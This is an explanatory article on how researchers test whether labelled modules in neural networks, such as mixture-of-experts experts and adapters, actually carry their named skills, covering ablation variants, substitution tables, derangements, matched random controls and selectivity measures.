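# Testing whether network modules carry the skills they are named for, by removing, swapping or randomising them at inference

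## What a labelled module is and what the tests ask

A labelled module is a separable part of a neural network, named after a skill, a subject or a language. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) introduced MiCRo, a set of small language models with four such modules in every layer. The researchers copied each layer of pretrained models four times and named the copies Language, Logic, Social and World, after four networks that neuroscientists have mapped in the human brain. In each layer, a small component called a router sends each token (a word or a piece of a word) to one of the four copies. Tokens from arithmetic problems go largely to Logic.

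The model's "logic" expert is active during arithmetic, but the model may or may not need it, since another expert might do the job nearly as well. To test whether the name is accurate, researchers switch the module off, run the task with a different module in its place, or assign modules at random, all without retraining the network. They then measure what changes.

An engineer who wants to serve only the mathematical part of a large model has to trust that its modules are named accurately, and so does a researcher who wants to trace a wrong answer to the module that produced it.

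### Experts, adapters and named operations

The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines modularity as the correspondence between the strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform. Under that definition, calling a component a module already implies that it performs a particular function, which is awkward when the function is in doubt. It is safer to define "module" structurally, as any part of a network that a researcher can remove or replace as a unit, and to use "label" for the skill, domain or language that someone claims the part handles.

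The modules in most of the recent tests are experts. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many parallel feed-forward networks take the place of the single one in a layer, and only a few of them run for any given token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the output of such a layer as

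$$y_t = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x_t)\, E_i(x_t), \qquad g_i(x_t) = \text{softmax}(W_g x_t)_i$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that represents the token at position $t$ when it reaches the layer. The router is the matrix $W_g$. Multiplying it by $x_t$ gives one score per expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The $k$ experts with the largest weights then run. Each expert $E_i$ turns $x_t$ into an output vector, and the layer adds these vectors together, each multiplied by its gate weight $g_i$. If $k$ is 2 and the router gives expert 5 a weight of 0.5 and expert 9 a weight of 0.3, the output is $0.5\,E_5(x_t) + 0.3\,E_9(x_t)$, and the other experts contribute nothing for this token. (Some models rescale the surviving weights so that they add up to one again.)

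MiCRo is unusual because each of its experts is a copy of a whole layer, including attention, and $k$ is 1. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tests a more typical model, Command A+, which has open weights and 218 billion parameters. It runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. The shared expert's term in the formula has no gate weight, and the router doesn't choose which tokens it gets, so nobody can label it by looking at the router's choices.

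An adapter is a small set of weights trained on top of a pretrained model. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library of that name, gives a general method that freezes the pretrained weights $\Theta$ and trains only the adapter weights $\Phi$ to minimise the loss $L$ on a dataset $D$.

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\})$$

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) builds $\Phi$ from small new layers inside the old network. These layers start close to the identity function, so the network at first behaves as it did before. The common kind today is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the original layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$, LoRA multiplies it by $W_0 + AB$, with $A$ tall and thin and $B$ short and wide. For a square $W_0$ of width 4,096 and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in $W_0$.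 Removing this kind of addition restores the original model exactly, which makes adapters the cleanest modules to remove or swap. Removing an expert from an MoE layer does not restore an earlier model, because the rest of the network was trained with the expert in place.

The neural module network is older than either of these uses in language models. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues proposed it in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015) as a way to answer questions about pictures. Their system parses the question and assembles a network to suit it from an inventory of small modules. A module called attend[dog] should produce a heat map over the image that is high where there are dogs, and one called measure should turn a heat map into an answer such as "yes" or a count. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from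 Compositional Neural Networks*, give a later example, in which the statement "All the dogs are black" becomes a short program made of nested calls to modules:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Going by their names, find should pick out every dog, and filter should keep only the black ones. The statement is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. The program reads like ordinary computer code, which is much of its appeal. But find and filter are learned functions, and they are usually trained only on whether the final answer is right.

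### Where the labels come from

Designers name the modules of a neural module network before training, whereas some other labels summarise what training produced. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) named each module for its input and output types and its "potential functionality". They noted that a module is merely a function with parameters, and that they did not restrict its behaviour during training. On that reading, the name "find" means only that the module could be useful for finding things.

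A label is better supported when it comes from the module's training data. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), a paper on training MoE models to be modular, discusses two methods, BTX and FlexOlmo, that divide the training text into domains such as mathematics or biomedicine and train a separate expert on each. Adapters are often named for their training data too. The one trained on Guaraní text is called the Guaraní adapter, and a person or a simple rule sends Guaraní text to it. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that this fixed routing assumes each module's specialisation is known in advance. MiCRo's labels come from both design and data. GPT-4o assigned each sentence in about 3,000 worked examples to one of the four experts, and in the first stage of training each expert processed the tokens of the sentences assigned to it. Still, a data label records only what a module was trained on.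 The module may have learned the subject, or some habit common to all the training sets, such as giving short answers.

The obvious place to start labelling the 128 anonymous experts in a finished MoE model is the router. Salomone and colleagues ran text of known kinds through Command A+ and recorded how much routing weight each expert received. For each of six labels (mathematics, code, general, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they selected the 16 experts with the highest lift, which ordinarily measures how far an expert's share of one kind of text exceeds its share of text overall. They treated the resulting names as hypotheses and fixed them before ablating anything. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) also infers a label after training. It identifies what it calls "cognitive experts" in reasoning models using normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures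 how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict.

The modules in an inventory need not have names. *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues, 2022) trains a set of "skills", which can be LoRA adapters, together with a table of zeros and ones that assigns skills to tasks. The table is learned during training, and researchers have to infer what each skill does from the tasks that use it.

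Labels inferred from routing can be misleading. According to Wang and colleagues, experts in standard MoE models tend to specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. An expert that receives a lot of traffic from legal text may therefore be processing the punctuation rather than the legal content.

Other labels come from a method that neuroscientists use, the localizer. To find the region of a brain that handles some function, they show a volunteer two sets of stimuli that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that function, and look for places that respond more strongly to one set. AlKhamissi (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, working with three co-authors, applied the idea to language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) sets out the steps for a contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers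 feed both sets to the model and record the activation of every unit (a single number in a layer's output) at the last token of each sentence, ignoring its sign. For each unit they compute Welch's t statistic,

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

where $m$, $s^2$ and $n$ are the mean activation, the variance and the number of sentences in each set. They keep the 1% of units with the largest values.

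For harder skills, the contrast is harder to design. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that handle reasoning about other minds by comparing ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated picture of the world, but only the first involves somebody's mind. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The units a localizer finds can be scattered across the network, so it labels a module only if they cluster there. AlKhamissi and colleagues used localizers this way to check the names that MiCRo's experts already had.

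### What a label can claim

Suppose somebody says of a module, "this is the Arabic expert." That could be any of three claims:

1. Activity: the module is active when the model processes Arabic.
2. Need: the model needs the module for Arabic, and does worse at Arabic without it.
3. Distinct content: the module holds something for Arabic that no other module holds, so that no other module can stand in for it.

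Being active on a skill's inputs, being needed for the skill and holding distinct content are separate properties, and none guarantees the others. An expert can be active on every line of Arabic and still be dispensable if other experts contain the same function. A module can also be needed without holding distinct content. If ten adapters each learned from a different kind of question but all mainly taught the model to answer in a few words, removing the one in use would make the score collapse, and replacing it with any of the other nine would restore the score. A module can also hold content that exists nowhere else in the network but that a given benchmark never tests, in which case removing it doesn't lower the score on that benchmark.

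Systems that use labelled modules often depend on each module having different content. *SKILL2STEER* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes methods that compile written instructions for a skill into a small block of parameters. The standard approach is to keep one block per skill and route each query to the matching block. This separation makes sense only if the blocks differ in ways that matter, and Li and Chen observe that earlier work had assumed this without testing it.

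Routing statistics measure only an expert's activity. In the MoE formula, the gate weight $g_i(x_t)$ depends on the incoming vector $x_t$ and the router's matrix $W_g$, but not on the expert's function $E_i$. If expert $i$ in one layer were replaced with a function that always returns zero, the router in that layer would still send it the same tokens with the same weights for a given text. Counting those tokens therefore cannot distinguish an expert that does essential work from one that does none. In a real model, the router and the experts are trained together, so receiving many tokens is a decent reason to suspect that an expert matters, but that still has to be tested.

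The test for need is to run the model again without the module. Engmann and colleagues do this for one expert and one token at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that the intact model gives to the actual next token, and $q_i$ the probability it gives with the output of expert $i$ set to zero. The loss is the negative log of that probability, so the importance of the expert at that token is the rise in loss,

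$$\log p - \log q_i$$

which is large when the model predicts much worse without the expert. They place the two kinds of evidence on different rungs of the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association on the first rung and intervention on the second, and in the three MoE models they audited, none of four standard usage statistics reliably predicted the change in loss.

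Localizers measure differences in activation inside the network, which is also only observational evidence. Jamaa and colleagues set the top 1% of localized units to zero in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, and this did not do significantly more damage than silencing random units or the least active ones. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units hurt performance significantly more than silencing the units that the mathematics localizer had picked. A localizer's label therefore needs the same causal check as a router's. These results don't discredit localizers in general, because ten stories per side is a small sample and earlier work on language units found that ablating them impaired language performance.

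Testing whether a module's content is distinct takes more than removing it. If performance falls after removal, something in that position was needed, but another module might have worked too. Substitution tests this by putting a differently labelled module in the same position and checking whether the skill survives.

Researchers who have run these interventions support three different views. The first is that modules or well-chosen groups of units carry the functions they are named for, and removing them damages the named skill far more than others. This view draws on MiCRo and on *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). The second is that a modular design does not by itself produce specialised modules, and a part with a clear name may do some other job or share its work with the rest of the network. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Subramanian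 and colleagues and Salomone and colleagues. The third, based on substitution tests such as those of Li and Chen, is that skill modules with different labels can all carry one general behaviour, which the model needs but which almost any of them can supply.

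## How ablation, substitution and random reassignment are run and scored

Researchers on every side of this disagreement use the same few operations, but a single name, such as "removing an expert", can refer to several different computations. In one model, two ways of removing experts left exactly the same experts running, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed between them by a factor of about 15,000.

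### Zeroing an expert and masking it

Suppose a layer has three experts, the router gives them the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a token, and only the two with the largest weights run. The layer's output is $0.5\,E_1 + 0.3\,E_2$. Expert 1 is labelled "logic", and a researcher wants to remove it.

One way is to let the router choose as usual and then replace the output of expert 1 with zeros, which leaves $0.3\,E_2$. Nothing takes the place of expert 1, so the layer contributes less than it normally would. Engmann and colleagues remove experts this way and record both the change in loss and the distance between the layer's output with and without the expert. If the distance is large but the loss barely changes, the expert changed the model's internal state in a way that had little effect on the prediction.

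The other common way is to mask the expert before the router chooses. The researcher lowers expert 1's logit (its raw router score, before the softmax) so far that it can't reach the top two. The router then picks experts 2 and 3, and the softmax divides the whole weight between them, giving $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The output becomes $0.6\,E_2 + 0.4\,E_3$. Expert 2 now has twice its original weight, and expert 3, which wasn't used in the intact run, supplies 40% of the mixture. Masking is therefore partly a substitution. If the model still solves logic problems afterwards, expert 1 may have been useless, or expert 3 may be a decent replacement for it.

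Researchers mask experts in slightly different ways. Salomone and colleagues set the logits to minus infinity in every MoE layer and confirmed that the masked experts went from processing thousands of tokens to none. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, lower the logit only to the smallest value in the layer, which is enough to keep the expert from running when 8 of 128 are selected. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) also tries a soft mask that subtracts 2 or 5 from the logit. Subtracting 2 multiplies the expert's weight relative to the others by about 0.14. A soft mask makes the expert less likely to run, but the expert can still be selected if its original logit was far enough above the others.

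There are two further variants, and the differences between all four depend on whether the model used the router's raw probabilities during training or rescaled the selected ones to add up to one. For the three-expert layer, the outputs are:

| Operation on expert 1 | Model trained with raw probabilities | Model trained with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | $0.5\,E_1 + 0.3\,E_2$ | $0.625\,E_1 + 0.375\,E_2$ |
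| Zeroing | $0.3\,E_2$ | $0.375\,E_2$ |
| Masking | $0.6\,E_2 + 0.4\,E_3$ | $0.6\,E_2 + 0.4\,E_3$ |
| Zeroing, then rescaling what is left | $1.0\,E_2$ | $1.0\,E_2$ |
| Choosing a replacement, but keeping the original probabilities | $0.3\,E_2 + 0.2\,E_3$ | $0.3\,E_2 + 0.2\,E_3$ |

(Masking gives the same result in both columns only because the layer has three experts. In a layer of 64, the two survivors' raw probabilities would add up to less than one.)

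Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, ran all four operations on five models, disabling the same half of the experts each time. They used only the training rule to predict which operation would do the most damage. In a model trained with raw probabilities, the selected weights add up to less than one. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one makes the experts' output too large relative to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. In a model trained with rescaled weights, keeping the original probabilities makes that output too small. The prediction held for all five models.

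The most striking case was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a raw-probability model with an intact perplexity of 9.00. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, so a score of 9 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Zeroing half of the experts raised perplexity to 17.21. Zeroing the same experts and rescaling the rest raised it to 258,621.64. Almost all of that increase came from rescaling the gate weights, but someone who saw only the rescaled result could easily conclude that the missing experts were indispensable.

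Zeroing and masking are both consistent with the training rule, but neither reliably does less damage. Zeroing did less damage than masking on DeepSeek-V2-Lite (17.21 against 45.20) but more on OLMoE (798.58 against 232.77). Drops from two papers are therefore hard to compare if one team zeroed and the other masked.

Interventions also vary in scope. Engmann and colleagues zero one expert in one layer at one token, while Salomone and colleagues mask 16 experts in every MoE layer for the whole text. In both cases, later layers run normally on an altered input, so their routers may send the token to different experts. Engmann and colleagues also checked that the loss returned to its original value after they removed the ablation, and that ablating an expert had a larger effect at a token where it was active than at one where it was inactive. These tests are easy to run, and without them a bug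 in the code that intercepts the expert's output could be mistaken for a finding about the expert.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

Zero is only one of the values that can take the place of a module's output. Write $M(x)$ for the output of the module on input $x$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the usual choices:

- Zero ablation replaces $M(x)$ with 0.
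- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $M$ over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with $M(x')$, the module's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation also borrows an output, but from an input chosen to match $x$ in everything except the information under test.

A module might output a single number that is always 4, 5 or 6, depending on the input, so later layers have only ever received numbers close to 5. Mean ablation sends them 5 every time, which removes the variation but keeps the average. Resample ablation sends the module's output for a different input, which is still 4, 5 or 6. Zero ablation sends 0, which the later layers have never received, so performance may drop even if the difference between 4 and 6 never mattered.

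Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts a misleading value that makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as unlike anything in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the module contributed. To reduce spoofing, their method, optimal ablation, replaces the module's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. That loss can't be higher than under zero, mean or resample ablation. Each of these inserts a value that is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

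The results differed widely on the one task where they compared all the methods. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage measured with zero ablation came from inserting the zero.

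Mean ablation isn't always the safer choice, though. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, prefers zero ablation because the workable versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

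The choice of reference set matters a good deal when the module has a broad label. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant in it. This helps when studying a narrow task, because generic grammar processing stays intact, but it can make the ablation a poor test of an "Arabic" expert. An average over Arabic text would preserve whatever the expert adds to all Arabic text, such as a steady push towards Arabic words, and this may be most of what the label refers to. An average over text in many languages would remove more of it.

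Adapters avoid some of these difficulties, since removing one restores a network that worked before anyone trained the adapter.

### Substitution and the table of scores

For a full substitution test, a researcher runs each task with each module and records the scores in a table, $A[t, m]$, where $t$ is the task and $m$ is the module used. Diagonal entries, such as $A[\text{logic}, \text{logic}]$, are scores with the labelled module, and the rest are scores with a wrong one. An extra column, $A[t, \varnothing]$, holds the scores with no module, so ten tasks and their ten modules require 110 runs.

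Substitution is easy with adapters because they all have the same shape and attach to the same frozen network. In an MoE layer, the researcher can copy one expert's weights over another's, so that the copy receives the tokens and gate weights meant for the expert it replaced.

Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MoTE*, give a real example. Their model answers questions about instructional videos. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on and five task experts, and each question passes through only one of the five. After training, they swapped the weights of two task experts in all layers and left the routes alone. For four of the tasks, the percentages of correct answers were:

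| Experts swapped | Name the current step | Name the next step | List the next steps | Name the whole activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 94.4 |
| Current and next | 21.5 | 17.4 | 50.5 | 94.4 |
| Next and list | 65.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 | 94.4 |
| List and activity | 65.1 | 50.3 | 5.0 | 15.4 |

Only the scores for the swapped tasks are informative, because the others could not have changed. For example, a question about the whole activity never passes through the expert for the current step. The score for listing the next steps falls from 50.5 to 30.7 with the expert for naming one next step, and to 5.0 with the expert for naming the whole activity. The two closely related experts share more than the distant ones do, or at least give more similar kinds of answer.

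The table has no row for the shared expert without a task expert. If the shared expert alone scored 5% on the current step, the wrong expert, at 21.5%, would be helping a little, but if it scored 40%, the wrong expert would be doing serious harm. Without this baseline, a swap can show that two modules differ, but not whether the replacement only lacks the right content or pushes the answer in the wrong direction. Li and Chen's wrong-skill control is a similar substitution test.

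### Random reassignment and modules that stay in place

A researcher can assign the trained modules to tasks or inputs at random and measure the average score instead of filling in the whole table. The modules' weights stay the same.

Random reassignment can give some inputs the right module by chance. The measured score then mixes right and wrong assignments, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. The simplest method draws one of the $n$ modules independently for each input, so it picks the right one with probability $1/n$. A random permutation instead shuffles the modules among the tasks so that each module still serves exactly one task. Each module stays in its own place with probability $1/n$, so on average one module doesn't move, however large $n$ is. With three modules, there are six permutations, of which one changes nothing, three swap two modules and leave the third in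 place, and two move all three.

A derangement is a permutation in which no module keeps its place. Every assignment is therefore wrong, so the average score includes no correctly placed modules. With more than a handful of modules, about 37% of random permutations are derangements, so a researcher can shuffle until one turns up, which takes fewer than three attempts on average.

Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, used an ordinary random permutation on a network with six modules, each of which processes part of an image. They shuffled which module received which region, without retraining. Accuracy fell by 31.9 percentage points on one visual reasoning task and by 23.2 on another, where the model was reduced to guessing. Of the 720 permutations of six modules, 455 leave at least one in place, so a derangement, which moves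 every module, might well have lowered accuracy further on the first task, though not on the second, where it was already at chance. Willems and colleagues conclude that the modules are not interchangeable, but add that the result does not show what any of them computes. The same limit applies to reassignment in general, because it tests whether the modules differ but not whether their labels describe the difference.

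Bandarkar and colleagues combined ablation with a derangement to test whether particular experts hold particular facts. For each of several hundred factual questions, they compared languages in which a model answered correctly with languages in which it failed, and picked up to 25 experts that received more weight in the successful runs. They then asked each question again with its own experts masked, and once more with another question's experts masked, reassigning the sets so that no question kept its own. In GLM-4.5-Air, masking a question's own experts turned 48.0% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 7.3% for another question's experts and 5.0% for the same number of random experts. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that the procedure rarely picked experts that matter for factual questions in general.

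They also found that masking a question's own experts turned 3.9% of the wrong answers into correct ones. They subtract this from the 48.0% of correct answers that became wrong to get what they call the rate difference, 44.1 points. The subtraction lowers the score of an ablation that merely makes the model erratic, since an erratic model will also get some answers right by chance. The rate difference is not the fall in accuracy, because one percentage is a share of the originally correct answers and the other is a share of the originally wrong ones.

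Reassignment can also test a rule for choosing modules. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) describes a fixed rule that allocates prompts to a set of LoRA experts. The expert that the rule favoured predicted the held-out response best on about 90% of prompts, compared with about 15% after the researchers shuffled the allocations across prompts. This score measures how often the allocated expert is the best one, which is a stricter test than whether it is good enough. It doesn't measure how much better that expert is than the others, so the margins could be very small.

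### Three modules, three patterns

In an invented example, a system has three modules, and its accuracy on each task is 80% with the right module and 40% with none. Three versions of the system differ only in their accuracy with a wrong module, which is 40%, 78% or 10%. If each task gets one of the three modules at random with equal probability, the expected accuracy is one third of 80% plus two thirds of the wrong-module accuracy. For the first version, that is $(80 + 40 + 40)/3 = 53.3$%.

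To compare the versions, divide what the system loses when a wrong module replaces the right one by what it loses when nothing does:

$$\frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} - \text{none}}$$

This ratio is a piece of arithmetic for the sake of the example, and not a standard metric.

| Version | Right | None | Wrong (also the score under a derangement) | Uniform random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
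| A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | $40/40 = 1.0$ |
| B | 80 | 40 | 78 | 78.7 | $2/40 = 0.05$ |
| C | 80 | 40 | 10 | 33.3 | $70/40 = 1.75$ |

Removing the module lowers the score by 40 points in all three versions, so ablation alone can't distinguish them. In version A, a wrong module does no better than an empty slot, so the right module's contribution is specific to its label. In version B, the wrong module recovers 38 of the 40 points, so the network needs a module there, but the other modules supply nearly everything the right one does. In version C, the wrong module does worse than an empty slot, so it must be interfering, perhaps by steering the model towards answers that suit another task.

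The column for uniform random assignment is harder to interpret. In version A the score is 53.3, well above the 40 that a wrong module gives, entirely because a third of the draws pick the right module. Someone who saw only that column might wrongly think that the modules share some content. The wrong-module score can be calculated from the 53.3 and the right-module score of 80, as $(3 \times 53.3 - 80)/2 = 40$, but a derangement gives it directly.

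*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026), a paper on merging several specialised models into one, scores its controls with a similar formula, the "retained fraction" $(\text{control} - \text{anchor})/(\text{default} - \text{anchor})$. If the default is the right module, the anchor is no module and the control is a wrong module, this fraction equals one minus the ratio above, so version B would retain 95%.

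Any such fraction can mislead in two ways. First, the denominator may be tiny. If the model scores 80% with the module and 78% without it, a ratio of 0.5 means a difference of one point, which could be chance, since an accuracy of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Comparing the two runs question by question reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Second, the average over wrong modules may hide differences between them. If one wrong module scores 70% and the other 10%, their average is 40%, and the system looks exactly like version A, although one pair of modules shares most of its content and the other pair clashes. The full table $A[t, m]$ would clearly show this difference.

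### The matched random control

Removing any part of a network tends to do some harm. Before attributing that harm to the loss of a particular skill, a researcher needs to know how much harm to expect from removing a part of that size. A matched random control estimates this by applying the same intervention to randomly chosen parts, matched in number or size, preferably several times.

Salomone and colleagues masked about ten random sets of 16 experts. They required the damage from a labelled set of 16 to exceed the random average by at least two standard deviations, a threshold they describe as a noise band, not a calibrated significance test. The height of the band was 0.64 nats per token for Arabic text and 0.08 for program code. A rise of 0.3 nats per token would therefore exceed the band for code but not for Arabic, so each skill needs its own random control.

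Number is the minimum to match on. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match the type of component as well. They study circuits, which are small sets of components that seem to carry out a task, at two levels of detail. At the coarse level the parts are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and at the fine level they are single neurons. If a circuit has three attention heads and fourteen feed-forward blocks, the control has the same numbers of each, drawn from outside the circuit. They define the necessity of a circuit as

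$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 72% after a random set of the same size as the circuit is removed, and 40% after the circuit itself is removed. Necessity is then $(72 - 40)/80 = 0.4$, which excludes the eight points the model would lose from any removal of that size.

Controls can also be matched by layer, since a removal can matter much more in some layers than in others. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into experts that can later be removed. It compares removing those experts with removing the same number of ordinary experts from each layer, over five random draws.

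A researcher who has many random draws can rank the real result among them. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) does this with single directions rather than whole modules. It takes each active expert in a layer, removes from its input the direction that the router uses to select it, and compares the rise in loss with the rise from removing each of 32 control directions. If the router's direction were no different from the controls, it would cause the largest rise of the 33 about 3% of the time.

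A control that matches number, type and layer can still mislead if it ignores how much the model uses the parts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that blocking one expert with a "temporal" label reduced the probability of the relevant words by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But one layer in that model has more than a thousand experts, so a randomly chosen one would rarely be in use on the test prompts, and blocking an unused expert changes nothing. Blocking two of the four labelled experts in the same test also had almost no effect, for the same reason. The comparison therefore shows that the temporal expert matters more than an average expert, but not that it matters more than another frequently used one.

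Labelled experts can also be less active than the random ones they are compared with. Cheng and colleagues zeroed the least active half of the experts in one of IBM's Granite models and got a perplexity of 112.63. Zeroing random halves gave between 11,428 and 93,759, because they included experts that the model relied on heavily. Removing a labelled set of less active experts could therefore do less damage than removing a random set, even if the labelled set were essential to its skill. A better control draws from experts that process about as many tokens as the labelled ones.

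### Selectivity and dissociation

A label such as "logic" also implies that the other skills don't need the module. The on-target effect of an intervention is the damage to the labelled skill, and the off-target effect is the damage to the other skills. Selectivity is how far the on-target effect exceeds the off-target effect. In one of the models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, removing the experts meant to hold hazardous biological knowledge lowered the score on a test of that knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, an on-target effect of 48.4 points. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 80.1% to 77.2%, an off-target effect of 2.9 points.

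There are different ways to combine the on-target and off-target effects into one verdict. Averaging the off-target effects can hide a large loss in one skill. If removing a module lowers the score on its own skill by 30 points, on four other skills by 1 point each and on a fifth by 26, the average off-target effect is only 6 points. For this or a similar reason, Salomone and colleagues use the worst off-target effect and require it to be at most one third of the on-target effect.

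Li and Subramani compare the effects of different ablations on a single task, whereas Salomone and colleagues compare one ablation's effects across skills. Li and Subramani's specificity gap is the drop on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop on that task when other tasks' circuits are ablated. This has the advantage that a fragile skill, which suffers whatever the researcher removes, isn't mistaken for one that depends specifically on its own circuit.

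Their results show why a random control cannot replace a test of selectivity. For most of the six tasks, ablating a coarse circuit did more damage than ablating its matched random set, so the circuits were necessary. But with one of the two methods for finding circuits, the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, meaning that ablating another task's circuit harmed performance almost as much as ablating the task's own. The circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which every task needed. For circuits made of single neurons, found with the same method, the gap was 29.4 points.

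Neuropsychologists have long dealt with the problem of fragile skills in patients with brain injuries, and the terms they use carry over. A single dissociation occurs when damage to one part impairs one skill and spares another. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to a second part impairs the second skill and spares the first. Suppose that removing the "logic" module costs 30 points on logic and 5 on social reasoning. That is a single dissociation, and there are two ways to continue it:

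| Module removed | Loss on logic | Loss on social reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 30 | 5 |
| Social, if logic is merely fragile | 30 | 5 |
| Social, if the modules are specialised | 4 | 35 |

If the results match the first and second rows, logic problems are easier to disrupt, and the results don't support the logic module's label. If they match the first and third rows, there is a double dissociation. Each skill survives the removal that damages the other, so fragility can't explain the result.

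A double dissociation means little if the network's design guarantees it. In the video model of Ali and colleagues, swapping one pair of experts damages two tasks and spares the others, and swapping a different pair reverses the pattern. But each question passes through only one task expert, so the spared tasks never used the swapped weights. The same pattern would be informative in a network whose router can send any token to any expert. Even then, only a substitution could show that no other module can replace the missing one.

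Accuracy must start well above chance to show how much damage an operation does. When Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in OLMoE, accuracy on a four-option test was between 24% and 27% under three different operations, about what guessing would give. Perplexity under the same operations ranged from 233 to 16,073. Accuracy at chance level cannot distinguish mild from severe damage, and any off-target skill that starts near that level will appear to be spared.

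### Random weights, and what each comparison isolates

In weight randomisation, the researcher replaces a module's weights with random values of matched size, for example by shuffling the numbers within each matrix. The module still serves its usual task but loses what it learned, whereas in random reassignment it keeps what it learned and serves the wrong task. Researchers have also used weight randomisation outside the study of modules. Engmann and colleagues recall that Adebayo and co-authors randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that drove a decision, could look the same afterwards. A map that doesn't change when the weights are randomised can't be explaining what the network learned.

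When the wrong module performs well in place of a labelled one, testing random weights helps explain why. If a randomised adapter also restores the score, the network only needs some disturbance in that position, and the adapter's training doesn't matter. If only the wrong adapter restores the score, it has learned something useful for the task despite its label. The sizes of the adapters' outputs should also be compared, because shuffled weights can produce much larger or smaller outputs than the trained ones, even though they contain the same numbers. A difference in output size alone can ruin a model's performance, as the rescaled gates of DeepSeek-V2-Lite demonstrate.

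The four conditions (the intact network, the module removed, a wrong module in its place, and random weights in its place) give six comparisons:

| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Intact and removed | The network's need for the module in that position, whatever the reason for it |
| Intact and wrong module | What the labelled module supplies and its replacement does not, plus any interference from the replacement |
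| Wrong module and removed | What a differently labelled module supplies for this task; if the score is lower than with no module, interference |
| Intact and random weights | Everything useful that the module learned, whether or not other modules learned it too, plus any harm from the random output |
| Wrong module and random weights | The value, for this task, of what another module learned from its own training |
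| Random weights and removed | The effect of putting an output with no learned content in that position |

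## The case that modules carry the functions they are named for

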